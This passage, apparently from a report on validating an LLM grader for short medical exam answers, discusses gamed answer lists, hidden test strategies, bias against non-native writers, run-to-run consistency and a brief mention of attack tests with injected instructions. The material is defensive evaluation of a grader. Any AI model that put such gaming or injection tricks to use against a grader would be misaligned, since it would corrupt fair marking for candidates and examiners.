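independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.1, 400 lists spread over NBME's 71 questions are worth about 273.

The board also needs a result for each question. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies of language models scoring short answers and found that some of the tasks that were easiest for human scorers were hardest for the models. An examiner therefore can't rely on intuition to pick out the risky questions. If 400 lists were divided among the 71 questions, each question would get five or six, and a grader that accepts 20% of lists on one question would have about a one in four chance of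 making no errors on that question.

Thirty lists per question would be more informative, though a question with no errors in 30 could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. The total would be 2,130 lists, equivalent to about 546 independent ones assuming the same correlation, which is also enough for the overall comparison. Case summaries and stem words would each need a separate set, because a pooled rate depends on how many of each type it includes.

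At least one gaming strategy should stay hidden from whoever writes the prompt. If the prompt contains a rule about lists, a test on lists shows how well the model follows that rule but gives little evidence of whether it would catch tricks nobody foresaw. The NBME team followed this principle with ACTA by leaving one kind of gamed answer out of its training, but they chose GPT-4's prompt by its results. A board could have one group write the prompt and another invent the hidden strategy, then test the finished prompt once on new questions. If the writers change the prompt after seeing the result, the next test needs a new hidden strategy.

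### Honest answers that look wrong

The same method can test for unfair rejections. The board starts with answers that humans have marked correct, changes only how they are written, and counts the marks lost. For "Guillain-Barré syndrome", it could try common misspellings, the abbreviation "GBS", and phrasing typical of people who learned English later in life.

Misspellings may be less of a problem for newer models than they were for GPT-4. *Measuring What Matters* found that random errors had almost no effect on scores until they affected more than about 30% of the characters. But those answers averaged 54 words, which gives a model plenty of context to work out a misspelled word. A two-word diagnosis gives it much less, and one wrong letter can turn the name of one drug or disease into another.

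The evidence on non-native writing is more worrying, although most of it comes from essays. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) changed the style of answers but kept their content the same. The models took roughly 0.9 to 1.35 points off essays for non-native phrasing, even though they were prompted not to penalise style. The effect was small in mathematics and programming. Short medical answers probably resemble those subjects more than they resemble essays, since the mark depends on a fact.

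*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that an open model's scores for TOEFL essays were consistently too high or too low depending on the writer's first language. The study did not establish whether this was bias or a real difference in proficiency, and it recommends checking results separately for each language group. A medical board can do this more easily by comparing rejection rates only among answers that human markers have accepted. Differences in English should then matter much less, and a higher rejection rate for one group would be hard to justify.

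Leaving candidates' names out of the prompt isn't enough to rule out bias. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native than for native writers when the model correctly guessed their language background from the essay. The guess may have affected the scores, or the essays with the most obvious non-native features may have been harder to score.

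Other results are mixed. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found little bias by race or age in seven of eight models, with gaps of up to 5% on two of the essay types. Hardy's experiments found racial discrimination by language models in high-stakes educational settings. Neither result replaces a test of the board's own check.

Such a test needs many honest answers. If the check rejects 7.5% of correct answers from native speakers, roughly GPT-4's observed rate for all candidates, the board needs about 275 correct answers from each group to detect a 15% rejection rate among non-native speakers. To detect a 10% rate, it needs about 2,000 from each group.

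The board should count gaming flags separately from lost marks, because a flag can lead to an accusation. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged non-native writers noticeably more often than native ones. A gaming check could also wrongly flag candidates who write in fragments or borrow words from the question because they are unsure of their English.

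The test should also include borderline answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that models agreed well with humans on fully correct and fully incorrect answers but less well on those in between, a weakness that a sample of mostly clear successes and failures would hide. They propose that accuracy should be consistent across the whole range of quality.

### Repeating the test

Professional standards published in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association and others treat consistency under relevant sources of variation as evidence of reliability. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* applies this idea to repeated runs of a model. The reliability of three averaged runs was between 0.977 and 0.992 for the three models, where 1 is perfect. Yet two runs of the GPT model gave the same score to only 36% of answers on average, and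 two runs of DeepSeek to 72%. Reliability was still high because scores varied far more between answers than between runs.

A board that marks answers right or wrong should therefore count how many marks change between runs, comparing single runs if the examination will use only one. Human graders are a fair comparison. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), repeated runs of the same model with the same settings agreed most closely, while human graders varied even between their own two sessions.

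Consistency doesn't make a grader accurate, however. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) points out that a model can make the same mistake on every run. When students are gaming the grader, a repeated mistake may be worse than random error, because students who discover a list that works can pass it on.

The check needs a new test whenever the model changes, even if the new model seems similar. The three models in the repeated-run study ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.9. But with the same pass mark, DeepSeek accepted 71% of the correct answers and Qianwen only 50%. A board that switched from DeepSeek to Qianwen without adjusting the pass mark would have failed many more students who were right.

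The board should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and keep a private set of genuine and gamed answers with the marks they received. It can rerun this set before each examination and look at every answer whose mark has changed. If the provider withdraws or changes the model, the board should repeat the full test, including the attack tests with injected instructions.

The last test should be a trial on live answers, with the check running but not affecting marks. Pearson does something similar to set the threshold for its template detector. According to Samant and colleagues, it runs the detector on recent answers at several thresholds and reads a sample of the flagged ones to make sure the detector doesn't penalise anyone unfairly. Reading only flagged answers finds false accusations but not the gamed answers the detector missed, so the board should also have humans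 read a random sample of the unflagged ones.
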